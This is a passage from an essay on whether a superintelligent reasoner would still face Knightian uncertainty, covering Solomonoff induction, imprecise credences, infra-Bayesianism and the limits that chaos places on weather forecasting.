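- **Competitive recursion:** rivals will respond to what the firm does and to what they expect it to do next, and the firm will respond to them in turn.

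Townsend and colleagues conclude that AI is limited in what it can do for entrepreneurs because parts of these problems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method much shorter than letting events unfold would give the answer.

Of the four problems, novelty would be the hardest for a superintelligence to remove with more data, for the reasons that Popper gave. A superintelligence could remove most of the firm's ignorance by gathering data. Things that are still unsettled can have odds, as a vote in a closely polled legislature does. Competition can have odds too when the possible moves are fixed. In rock, paper, scissors, the best way to play against an expert is to choose each move a third of the time, and a good opponent will do the same. But if the players can invent new moves, competition involves novelty as well.

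Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) think AI is a reason to reconsider the concept of Knightian uncertainty. Their commentary, *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, responds to the article by Townsend and colleagues, who take the concept as given and ask how well AI copes with it.

Knightian uncertainty could belong to the world or to the person facing it. In another exchange in the same journal, Packard and Clark defend the first view, arguing that we can imagine an undetermined future but can't know it, because there is nothing there to know yet. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, think Knight held a mixed view, in which uncertainty comes from both real indeterminism in the world and people's partial knowledge and subjective beliefs. They quote Sharon Alvarez and Jay Barney, who argue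 that some opportunities come into being only when entrepreneurs act, so information about them doesn't exist beforehand and nobody can collect it.

If Knight's view was mixed, AI should reduce the uncertainty that comes from partial knowledge but not the uncertainty that comes from information that doesn't exist. How much this limit matters depends on how common the second kind is. Hunt, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Pivot, persist or perish?*, argue that updating by Bayes' rule helps entrepreneurs when information is incomplete but knowable, and can lead to failure when their environment changes unexpectedly. But they say that truly unknowable conditions are very rare, and that founders usually face partly knowable circumstances. Gans (2025), in *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, adds Knightian uncertainty to a Bayesian theory of how entrepreneurs behave and finds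 that the theory's key predictions about experiments, financing and strategy still hold.

Generative AI has also made it easier to list possibilities than to judge them. Ramoglou and his co-authors argue in *Opportunity or machine hallucination* that machines can now produce business ideas at almost no cost, so the scarce skill is telling which ones could work. A firm with ten thousand suggestions has a much longer list than before, but it still doesn't know how likely each one is to succeed.

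### Giving credence to what nobody has thought of

Nate Soares, the AI safety researcher who would reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of", has a reply to Kay and King. He thinks black swans (unforeseen events with large effects) happen mainly because reasoners overlook a hypothesis that their evidence already supports. A reasoner who knows this can look for information that would add hypotheses to its list, and can expect its credences to change a lot.

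His example is whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years. He would first estimate the probability from the possibilities he can think of. He would then ask whether the average surprise would make a cure more or less likely, and adjust the estimate if he had a view. If he had no view, he would keep the estimate but expect it to change.

Even a small credence that a model is wrong in some unforeseen way can matter a great deal. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. If prices followed the bell curve, the probability of one such move would be about 3 in 10^138. Kay and King criticised the remark. *Review of the book John Kay and Mervyn King, Radical Uncertainty*, written by researchers in uncertainty, objects that a price can move by 25 times its standard deviation, and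 that Kay and King are sometimes confused about probabilities. The objection is fair, but the moves do discredit the bell curve. If the bank had given a credence of 1 in 1,000 to its model being wrong in some way it hadn't thought of, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such a move in that case, the move would have had a probability of at least one in a million.

Soares also says that an ideal reasoner wouldn't need this extra entry, as long as the universe is computable. Such a reasoner would use a method that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It has five steps:

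1. Write everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Choose a universal computer, one that can run any program, and treat each program as a hypothesis about what produces the string.
3. Give each program a weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in binary digits, so that each extra digit halves the weight.
4. Discard every program whose output doesn't begin with the observed string.
5. To predict the next digit, add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 0 next, do the same for those that print a 1, and scale the two totals to sum to 1.

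Suppose the string so far is 010101, and only two programs remain. One has 10 digits and prints "01" forever. The other has 15 digits and prints 010101, then 1s forever. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97 per cent. With a real universal computer, infinitely many other programs would also remain.

This method gives every computable pattern a probability above zero, so if the world is computable, the pattern behind any future invention is already on its list. Solomonoff also proved that the method learns quickly. If a computable random process produces the string, the expected total of the method's squared errors over the whole infinite string is at most about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program for that process. If that program has a billion digits, the method's probabilities would be off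 by 0.1 or more on at most about 35 billion digits, on average. A video feed of 10 million digits a second would supply that many in an hour.

This result is about the strongest support one could want for the view that data would make probabilities sharp, but it counts all errors equally. Most of the digits in a video feed encode things like walls and sky, and the few that first show that a war has begun could be among those the method gets wrong.

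The method has two serious limits, and one is that nobody can run it. To discard the programs that don't fit, a reasoner must know what each program will print. A program that has printed nothing for a year might start printing the right digits tomorrow or never print anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can always tell which. A reasoner could limit the length and running time of programs, but there would still be far too many to check. There are 2^300 strings of 300 binary digits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a string that long can hold only about 40 letters of ordinary text.

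The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. For any such predictor, a program can run it on the binary digits so far and print whichever next digit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor will then never give the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, no matter how many digits it observes, even though the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. Ordinary Bayesian learning relies on realizability, the assumption that the true description of the world is among the reasoner's hypotheses, and Putnam's program breaks that assumption for any computable predictor.

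The other limit is that the weights depend on the choice of universal computer, because a program that is short on one may be long on another. The difference is limited, since any universal computer can imitate any other with a translating program, but it can still be large. If translation takes 10 binary digits in either direction, two computers can differ by a factor of about 1,000 in the weight they give a hypothesis, and about a million in the odds between two hypotheses. A long record makes up for this. But when there is hardly any record, as with the first century of a new form of government, two reasoners using different computers would get different sharp probabilities, and neither could show that its computer was the right one. Solomonoff's method lists every computable possibility, but the odds still depend on an arbitrary choice.

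### What a physical reasoner could list

Even a complete list might not contain possibilities in a form a reasoner could use. A library that held every possible page of text would contain all the scientific papers of the next thousand years, but its owner would know no more science, because she couldn't tell those pages from the rest. Solomonoff's list has a similar problem because a program can generate a world where people trade a new product without labeling the product.

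*Economics for a creative world* makes a related claim, that the economy's set of possibilities changes in ways nobody can state in advance. The laws of physics may already determine which arrangements of matter, and therefore which economies, are possible, but a firm deciding what to build can't do much with a list of arrangements of atoms. According to *Creative Evolution in Economics*, people who meet something new have to add states to their picture of the world, reclassify the old ones, or revise how one state turns into another. A reasoner with a complete physical list would still have to make such changes.

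A superintelligence would be very good at finding the useful possibilities on such a list, particularly those that follow from things people already know but haven't put together. Many black swans are like this. The couple who planned their 2020 wedding never thought of a ban on gatherings, but epidemiologists knew that cities had imposed such bans in 1918. A superintelligence would have listed a ban as a possibility and probably given it a reasonable probability.

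A superintelligence would do less well at listing possibilities when the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet. Before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, nobody had much reason to favor the idea that atoms hold a vast store of energy over countless other ideas about matter. A superintelligence in 1890 might have listed that idea, but it couldn't have known to take it seriously without doing the experiments. It would do worst at listing what other superintelligences would think of. So ability and data would greatly reduce the number of unforeseen possibilities but not eliminate them.

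### Acting on a catch-all

Potential surprise lets a reasoner keep a catch-all hypothesis, such as "something I haven't thought of", without giving it a probability, but expected utility requires both a probability and a value for it. Ngo suggests estimating the probability from the kind of evidence behind one's views, such as how long one has thought about a subject and how many successful predictions one has made. He thinks the catch-all seldom affects decisions, because people can't do much about possibilities they haven't conceived of, so the best plan is usually the one their models support.

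That is true when a surprise would affect all the options in much the same way, but some options often hold up better to surprises than others. Suppose a company can build a warehouse with machinery designed for its current products or a plain one that it could adapt to almost anything. The specialised warehouse is worth 10 million dollars more if the company has listed the future that occurs, and the plain one is worth 40 million more if it hasn't. The plain warehouse is the better choice if the probability of an unlisted future is above 20 per cent. The company can make that choice without knowing what the surprise would be, though it needs some idea of what surprises usually cost.

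The planners of the bin Laden raid did something similar when they sent spare helicopters. They had practised at a replica of the compound that had a wire fence instead of the solid outer wall. In Abbottabad the real wall helped trap the air beneath one helicopter, which lost lift and crashed. The planners hadn't foreseen this cause, but the spare helicopters got everyone out.

A catch-all is much less useful when the surprises could make an option either much better or much worse. Suppose a foundation thinks that funding a new field of research would do 5 units of good if nothing unforeseen happens. It gives a credence of 0.3 to an unforeseen discovery, which could do anything from 100 units of harm to 100 units of good. The expected value of funding the field is then somewhere between −26.5 and 33.5. Soares would say that if the foundation has no reason to expect harm over good, the two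 cancel out and it should go ahead. Defenders of sets of probabilities would say that having no reason to favour either isn't evidence that they balance. They seem to be right about this case, since nothing is known about what the catch-all contains. The foundation may assume a balance to make a decision, but the assumption doesn't come from its evidence.

Some people draw a stronger conclusion, that we are unaware of so many consequences of our acts that we can't rank the acts at all. *The Learning Trap* accepts this for single acts but not for policies. In its simulation, an agent that picks freely among options it can't compare learns from acting, and the number of such options falls from eleven to one. An agent that always falls back on a default never learns enough to compare them. This is a good reason to experiment when results come back quickly, but it doesn't help the foundation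 much if the discovery is eighty years away.

Counting how often past inventors failed to foresee an invention's main use would give one starting probability for a catch-all. Researchers could also test whether an AI system can estimate how incomplete its own lists are. They could give it only records from before a certain year, ask it to list the developments that might matter most over the next twenty years, and ask for the probability that the most important one isn't on its list. They could repeat this for many years and subjects. If the system's probabilities matched the share of misses decade after decade, "something I haven't thought of" would turn out to be an ordinary risk. If the share of misses varied widely and the system couldn't predict when it would be high, Kay and King would have the better case. The old records would have to contain no hints of later events, and good results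 might still not carry over to discoveries made by machines.

Games would allow many more trials. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes testing whether agents can adapt when a game's rules change with no warning, no earlier data and no access to a model of the game. If people wrote the changes, a superintelligence might anticipate most of them, so a harder test would have another superintelligence invent them. Putnam's argument implies that the system being tested would do badly if its opponent could run a copy of it, so the result would depend partly on how well each could keep its workings secret.

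## The case for keeping a set of probabilities however able the reasoner

A reasoner that has listed every possible outcome may still lack evidence about how likely each one is. Some philosophers and statisticians think that it should then keep a set of probabilities, and that more intelligence would not change this. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects this view but illustrates its appeal well. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics about such people and no symmetry to go by, and nothing favours 54 per cent over 18 or 91. Elga points out that, on this view, faster computers or a better brain would not help someone with only your evidence.

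Isaac Levi distinguished a person who has an exact credence but can't identify it by introspection from one who knows her own mind perfectly and has no exact credence. Nate Soares attributes vague credences to a reasoner's limits, which fits the first person, but Levi thought the second might be responding correctly to her evidence. The statistician Peter Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1991 that when there is little information, reasoning can't be expected to reveal a most probable hypothesis, "no matter how clever or thorough" it is. The philosopher James Joyce would represent a reasoner's beliefs with the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not exclude. For a coin known to be fair, every function in the set gives heads 0.5, and for a coin of unknown bias, the values range from 0 to 1.

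Miriam Schoenfield defends the opposite view, that evidence always supports a precise credence and that only reasoners with limited abilities may fall short of it. According to the encyclopedia, though, her argument shows that some vagueness comes from complicated evidence but gives no reason to think that all of it does.

Even plentiful data may not determine a single probability. Suppose engineers plan a power station with two cooling systems. Long records from other stations show that each system is out of action on one day in 1,000, but nobody has used the two together. Both will be out on one day in a million if they fail independently, on one day in 1,000 if the same faults always stop both, and never if neither fails while the other is out. More records of each system alone would not narrow that range.

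A superintelligence could check the designs for shared parts and rule out most of the range. But it could not observe every combination of things. There are more than 10^23 ways to choose ten drugs from a thousand, so no medical database could cover them all, and any reasoner would have to infer the effects of the rest from the combinations it knew about. Even if it did this very well, the evidence would still leave some room for judgement about how far to trust those inferences, especially for combinations unlike any it had seen.

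Anthony DiGiovanni argues for indeterminate beliefs, and against precise Bayesianism, in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). The dispute matters in practice because some people argue from indeterminate beliefs that an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring any act to any other. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that links to Elga's paper, dismisses that worry, arguing that credences should be sharp.

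### When evidence widens the range

Keeping a set of probabilities has an odd consequence that philosophers call dilation. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a claim you know nothing about, such as that a certain medieval abbot was left-handed. She writes whichever is true, "left-handed" or "not left-handed", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. She hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, and it lands with "left-handed" facing up.

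Before the toss, every member of your committee gave heads a probability of 1/2. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the abbot was left-handed, so each member's credence in heads must equal their credence that he was left-handed. If those credences run from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now does too. The same would have happened if the other side had landed up. White thinks this is a defect, since you knew beforehand that your credence would spread out whichever side you saw, and so perhaps it should have been spread out already.

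However, each probability function in the set has updated correctly. The toss is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence about the abbot is exactly 1/2, and the reasoner uses a set because nothing supports that figure. So dilation is strange but not absurd. It also means that more data doesn't always make credences sharper, because evidence can widen their range when its meaning depends on something the reasoner doesn't know.

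### Priors that never narrow

A worse problem arises when the set is too generous. In the example of the failing valves, each committee member's starting guess *t* counted as much as *s* earlier tests, with *s* fixed at 2, and the range of credences narrowed quickly. Now let the committee include guesses of every strength. By the same formula, after 9,998 tests with 7,498 failures, a member who started with a guess of 0.01 worth a billion tests has a credence of

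(7,498 + 10,000,000) / (9,998 + 1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.01

Another member, whose guess of 0.99 was just as strong, is still at about 0.99. A trillion more tests would bring both close to the true rate, but members with even stronger guesses would have barely moved. Every member eventually learns, but the committee's range stays from 0 to 1 after any number of observations. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and it also appears when there are only two hypotheses and the committee's credences in one of them cover everything from 0 to 1.

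A set of probabilities that includes opinions ten thousand tests can't shift seems a poor picture of ignorance, because a person who knows nothing about a valve has no reason to hold such an opinion. But Joyce's description of the set seems to allow such opinions, because no evidence excludes them before the first test. Walley accepted that someone who starts with this kind of complete ignorance learns nothing, and recommended sets that come close to it without reaching it. Susanna Rinard concluded that the completely open set is never a legitimate state of belief.

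Following Walley's advice means limiting *s*. After 9,998 tests, the range is 0.0002 wide with a limit of 2 and 0.09 wide with a limit of 1,000. The limit is itself an exact number, and defenders of sets object to exact numbers that the evidence doesn't support. They can reply that the set may have vague edges, and that the choice of limit matters less as the record grows. This reply works well for valves, where a superintelligence could also learn a sensible limit from thousands of other kinds of valve, but it is weaker where the record is short.

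Another remedy is to expel members whose predictions were very bad. The member who started at 0.01 gave the actual test results a probability more than 10^12,000 times smaller than a member who started at 0.75 did. If the committee drops every member whose probability for those results was less than a thousandth of the best member's, the remaining credences run from about 0.73 to 0.77, and they keep narrowing as tests accumulate. The encyclopedia mentions a rule of this general kind but describes it as needing more work, and the cut-off is again a matter of choice. Belief inertia is still a reason to choose the set carefully, but it doesn't show that every set is useless.

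### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is about action. Someone offers you two bets on rain, one right after the other. You know about both in advance, learn nothing about the weather in between, and care only about money.

| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | Lose 10 dollars | Win 15 dollars |
| Bet B only | Win 15 dollars | Lose 10 dollars |
| Both bets | Win 5 dollars | Win 5 dollars |
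| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a sharp credence in rain accepts A if that credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. Elga thinks any perfectly rational agent must do the same, because refusing both is sure to be worse than accepting both. If an agent's credences in rain instead run from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from −5 to 12.50 dollars and that of B from −7.50 to 10 dollars. Both ranges include zero, so they don't settle whether the agent should accept either bet.

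Levi's rule allows you to refuse each bet, and so both. Levi accepted this consequence, but Elga finds it absurd. A stricter rule would have you bet as if your credence were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. You would then never refuse both bets, but you would have to put an exact value, 45 dollars, on a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains. Elga asks how evidence that can't support an exact credence can support an exact price.

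Your earlier choices might instead constrain your later ones. Perhaps refusing A should narrow your credences to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that you accept B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain, although your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Or you could keep your credences and plan to accept B if you refuse A. Elga objects to this with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences for her as it would if nobody had ever offered A. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B after refusing A, yet leave her free to refuse B if A was never offered.

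Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014), replied that some rules for sets of probabilities do forbid refusing both bets. One such rule ranks whole plans by their lowest expected value. Taking both bets guarantees 5 dollars, while the lowest expected value is −5 for A alone, −7.50 for B alone and 0 for neither, so an agent following this rule plans to take both. Once it has taken A, it has no reason to abandon the plan, because refusing B would leave it with a lowest expected value of −5. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) corrected what he had written about a rule of this kind.

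In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with a set of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the encyclopedia, they also think the rule Chandler favours has counterintuitive results in other problems, and they defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets. Sarah Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), arguing that people's conflicting intuitions about such sequences are evidence for imprecise credences.

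A machine's designer can worry less about whether Sally is irrational than about whether she loses money, and she doesn't lose money if she keeps her plan. Elga is right that nothing in her preferences about money explains why she should keep it, but a designer could build an agent that keeps its plans, much as Thornley proposed for agents with gaps in their preferences. That agent would never end up with nothing when it could have had 5 dollars for certain.

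Elga also says that his conclusion doesn't imply that a given body of evidence supports only one probability function. Two perfectly rational agents with the same evidence about rain could have credences of 0.2 and 0.7, as long as each credence was exact. So even if his argument succeeds, Knightian uncertainty remains, as it does for the two machines whose exact credences about copper differ.

### A reasoner inside the world

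A separate argument for sets comes from people who design learning agents. They worry about agents that lack realizability, as every computable predictor does when it faces Putnam's program. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example. An agent watches a coin and assumes that each toss has the same unknown chance of heads, with every chance equally likely at the start. The tosses actually follow the pattern 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on.

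After 1,023 tosses, 341 have been heads, and the agent gives heads a probability of 342/1,025, about 1/3. The next 1,024 tosses all land heads, a run to which the agent had given a probability below 10^−280. It takes 341 of those heads before the agent thinks heads as likely as tails. By the end of the run its probability of heads is about 2/3, and then 2,048 tails follow. The runs keep alternating and doubling in length, so the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and more data never settles the agent's estimate.

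A more capable agent would have this pattern on its list, since a very short program produces it. But no agent can list everything. A computer that represented the whole world exactly would have to represent itself, including its representation of the world, and still have room for everything else. Gelb calls a related limit irreflexivity, meaning that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. She quotes the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who says Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity.

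A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that learning always requires the ability to compute each hypothesis. Suppose you know that a machine reports either the size of the largest group of mutual acquaintances at a party or the size of the largest group of mutual strangers. Both are very hard to calculate for a big party. But you can find out which it reports by describing a party of 50 people who all know one another, since the answer will be 50 for acquaintances and 1 for strangers. A reply granted the point but called such cases contrived. It seems very unlikely that anyone could list hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn from and that included an exact description of the universe.

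Other agents make this worse. Gelb imagines a powerful predictor called Omega who has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. Omega asks one of them, and Bob, a Bayesian, may bet on the answer. He wins 1.10 dollars if he is right and loses 1 dollar if he is wrong. Whatever probability Bob gives to "yes", he thinks at least one answer has an even chance or better, so he always sees a good bet. But Omega knows how Bob would answer each question and asks one he will get wrong if it can. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average instead of gaining 5 cents.

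Bob could avoid losing by giving some credence to the possibility that Omega picks the questions he will get wrong. He would then have to treat his own bet as evidence about the answer, which Gelb thinks is an odd way to see the world, though it accurately describes this game. Bob could also choose his answers by tossing a coin, and if Omega couldn't foresee the toss, he would gain 5 cents a round. An agent with a set of probabilities that allows for every way Omega might choose the question doesn't need to work out Omega's method. It refuses every predictable bet because each one loses under some member of the set.

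### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed these ideas into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that learn with sets of generalised probability measures and judge policies by their worst case. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Appel wrote as Diffractor, argues that an agent that can't learn the true environment may still learn some of its properties. Suppose every second digit of a sequence is 0, and something too complicated for the agent to model produces the others. A hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions that make every second digit 0. This set contains the true distribution without describing the other digits. The range of probabilities for those digits stays at 0 to 1 however many the agent sees. A range that never narrows was a defect in the valve committee, but it is reasonable when an opponent might be choosing the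 digits.

An ordinary set of probability distributions turns out to be insufficient, because updating each distribution by Bayes' rule can make an agent abandon its own best plan. Appel's example has a fair coin, which the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". The agent faces one of two worlds and has no probability for which:

- In the copying world, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise.
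- In the reversing world, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands, which has an expected reward of 0.5 in the copying world and 0.75 in the reversing world. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent only updates its probabilities in each world by Bayes' rule, "heads" and "tails" look equally good, since each earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The agent no longer takes into account the high reward it would have earned in the copying world had the coin landed tails.

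Infra-Bayesianism keeps that information in an offset. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simple version of the mathematics. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. If E_μ(*f*) is the average of a reward *f* under μ, that member values *f* at

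λ × E_μ(f) + b

The lower expectation of *f* is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. When the agent observes something, each member keeps only the probability of histories that fit the observation. The expected reward from the histories that the observation rules out goes into the offset:

new b = old b + λ × (expected reward from the histories ruled out)

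In the coin example, the tails branch had an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the copying world and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the reversing world. These values become the offsets, and the heads branch keeps its probability of 0.5.

| After the coin lands heads | Copying world | Reversing world | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads", Bayes' rule alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Say "tails", Bayes' rule alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
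| Say "heads", with offsets | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails", with offsets | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

With the offsets, the agent still prefers "tails", as it did before the toss. The last step rescales the set so that a constant reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. Here that means subtracting 0.25 from every value and dividing by 0.5, which doesn't change the ranking.

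If the set has only one member, the same rule becomes Bayes' rule. For example, if the copying world is the only member, its scale and offset are both 0.5 after the coin lands heads. Rescaling subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5, which leaves an offset of 0 and an ordinary conditional probability. An offset matters only when members have different ones, because adding the same amount to every option can't change which is best. Aryal and colleagues confirmed in software that their one-member agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

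The offsets have a drawback. Because they record rewards, the agent's updated beliefs depend on its goals and on what it planned to do in situations that never arose. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same starting set and the same evidence but different goals can end up with different sets. A Bayesian would object that this confuses what is true with what is desirable.

The agent also has to learn which set of probabilities describes its world. It can do this by giving ordinary probabilities to several sets and updating them as evidence comes in. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this kind of learning for bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. Its learner aims only to do as well as the true set guarantees, which is easier than doing as well as possible in hindsight. Suppose the true set guarantees 40 cents from one option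 and 30 cents from another, but the second option happens to pay 70 cents every time. An agent that keeps choosing the first option meets its target. To do better, it needs a more specific hypothesis about the second option. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore also depends on having a good list of hypotheses, but it has the advantage that they can be true without being complete.

### Whether greater ability closes the gap

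Greater ability would help a great deal in forecasting much of the natural world. A superintelligence could consider far more detailed hypotheses about copper deposits or cooling systems than any human could. None would be exactly true, so realizability would fail, but a Bayesian with a slightly wrong model of a copper deposit usually makes slightly wrong forecasts. Nearly every useful scientific model has this flaw, and people still get good probabilities from such models.

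Greater capacity does much less to improve a reasoner's knowledge of itself, because doubling its memory also doubles the memory it would have to model. It may not need a complete self-model for most purposes, since people plan their weeks without knowing the state of their neurons. But a system that redesigns itself or builds a more capable successor has to predict something it can't fully represent.

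Other systems are a larger source of uncertainty. Suppose a superintelligence runs on 1 per cent of the world's computing power. Even if it did nothing else, it could reproduce only about 1 per cent of what the other machines were doing, step by step, and this share would stay the same if every chip became 100 times as fast. It wouldn't always need to reproduce every step, because many of the machines might be running the same program, and it could predict others well enough from their goals. But Gelb points out that two agents can't both model each other completely. If Omega and Bob had perfect models of each other, Bob would have a perfect model of himself, which is impossible.

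A single superintelligence far ahead of everything else would face a smaller gap than humans do, but one among many equals might not. The gap would also depend on whether the other agents gained from being unpredictable. A trading partner has reason to let others inspect its code and plans, and then even a modest model of it can give reliable odds. An opponent gains by learning what you expect and doing something else. Playing at random, as in rock, paper, scissors, protects you only while your opponent can neither predict your choices nor invent a new move.

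## Whether chaos and computational irreducibility leave probabilities undefined

Chaos can make a physical system hard to predict even when no opponent is trying to be unpredictable, and Heninger and Johnson argue that this limits what even a superintelligence can foresee. Unlike Laplace's intellect, a physical reasoner always starts with some error in its knowledge of the system, and in a chaotic system that error grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. This would be Knightian uncertainty only if the reasoner no longer had reliable probabilities at that point.

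### The prediction horizon

Suppose that errors in some system grow at a constant rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time *t*, a small initial error has become

error = initial error × e^(λt)

The forecast is useful until this error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

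If errors double every two days, then e^(2λ) = 2, so λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gains (ln 1,000)/λ, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. To see one more year ahead, she would need measurements about 10^55 times more precise. Tolerating errors twice as large adds only two days.

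Heninger (2023) works through the same growth on a simplified pinball table, where the ball bounces without friction among three disks of radius 2 cm that stand 5 cm apart. If the ball's path is off by a small distance of *d* centimetres, it hits the curved disk at a point where the surface direction differs by at least *d*/2 radians. The bounce doubles that angle, so over the 5 cm to the next disk the true and predicted paths separate by at least 5*d* centimetres. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, therefore reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is enough to decide whether the ball hits the next disk.

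Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out aiming the ball more precisely than to within about an atom's width. By a rough calculation, though, the limit for a ball as heavy as 80 grams is about 10^−17 metres, which would make about 22 bounces predictable. But the ball and the disks consist of jostling atoms, so an atom-sized error is realistic, and even a ten-million-fold improvement would add only ten predictable bounces.

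Heninger concludes that chaos also limits a player's skill. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, called this a non sequitur because the simplified table has no player. Heninger's own description of professional pinball supports the objection. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that brings it back, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. Someone who can correct the ball's course every second only needs to predict its path a second ahead. The prediction horizon matters most to a reasoner that has to act once and then wait.

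### Why the weather may have a fixed limit

The formula assumes that errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, but in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. According to Palmer's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days, errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still.

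Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that a model can forecast cyclones 7 days ahead, and that its owners buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. The model now includes smaller weather features, but if errors in those features grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days. If the owners went on forever, the total would be

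7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 14 days

In ordinary chaos, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes if her measurements are precise enough. If Lorenz was right, there is a time beyond which she could not predict unless her measurements were perfect. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, and noted in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, have this property.

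Simulations suggest that better measurements might extend weather forecasts only up to a limit. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a physics-based weather model from sets of five nearly identical starting states. They shrank the differences between the states from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that, and timed how long each set of forecasts took to drift apart by a fixed amount. Until the differences reached about a tenth of today's errors, each reduction lengthened that time, as the formula predicts. With smaller differences, the errors grew faster at first, and the time levelled off at about 12 or 13 days. The exact limit depends on the amount of drift chosen, and every run started from the same date in June 2021.

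Machine-learning models briefly seemed to show something different. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. They adjusted each starting state until the forecast fitted the weather that had actually followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average. When they tuned 61 of the starting states over 32 days, the forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33. They argued that such starting states could hardly exist unless the real atmosphere was at least that predictable on large scales.

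Nobody could have found those starting states in advance, and the adjustments may have made up for GraphCast's own flaws as well as for errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day.

Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes their original result look weaker. They left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast to fit the weather that followed. Over ten days, this cut its error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting the starting states, so a good fit doesn't show which of the two was wrong. They then accepted a change to a starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starting states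 alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31 per cent instead of 79. Vonich and Hakim say that overfitting, meaning a close fit to one stretch of weather that reveals nothing general, makes them less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on prediction.

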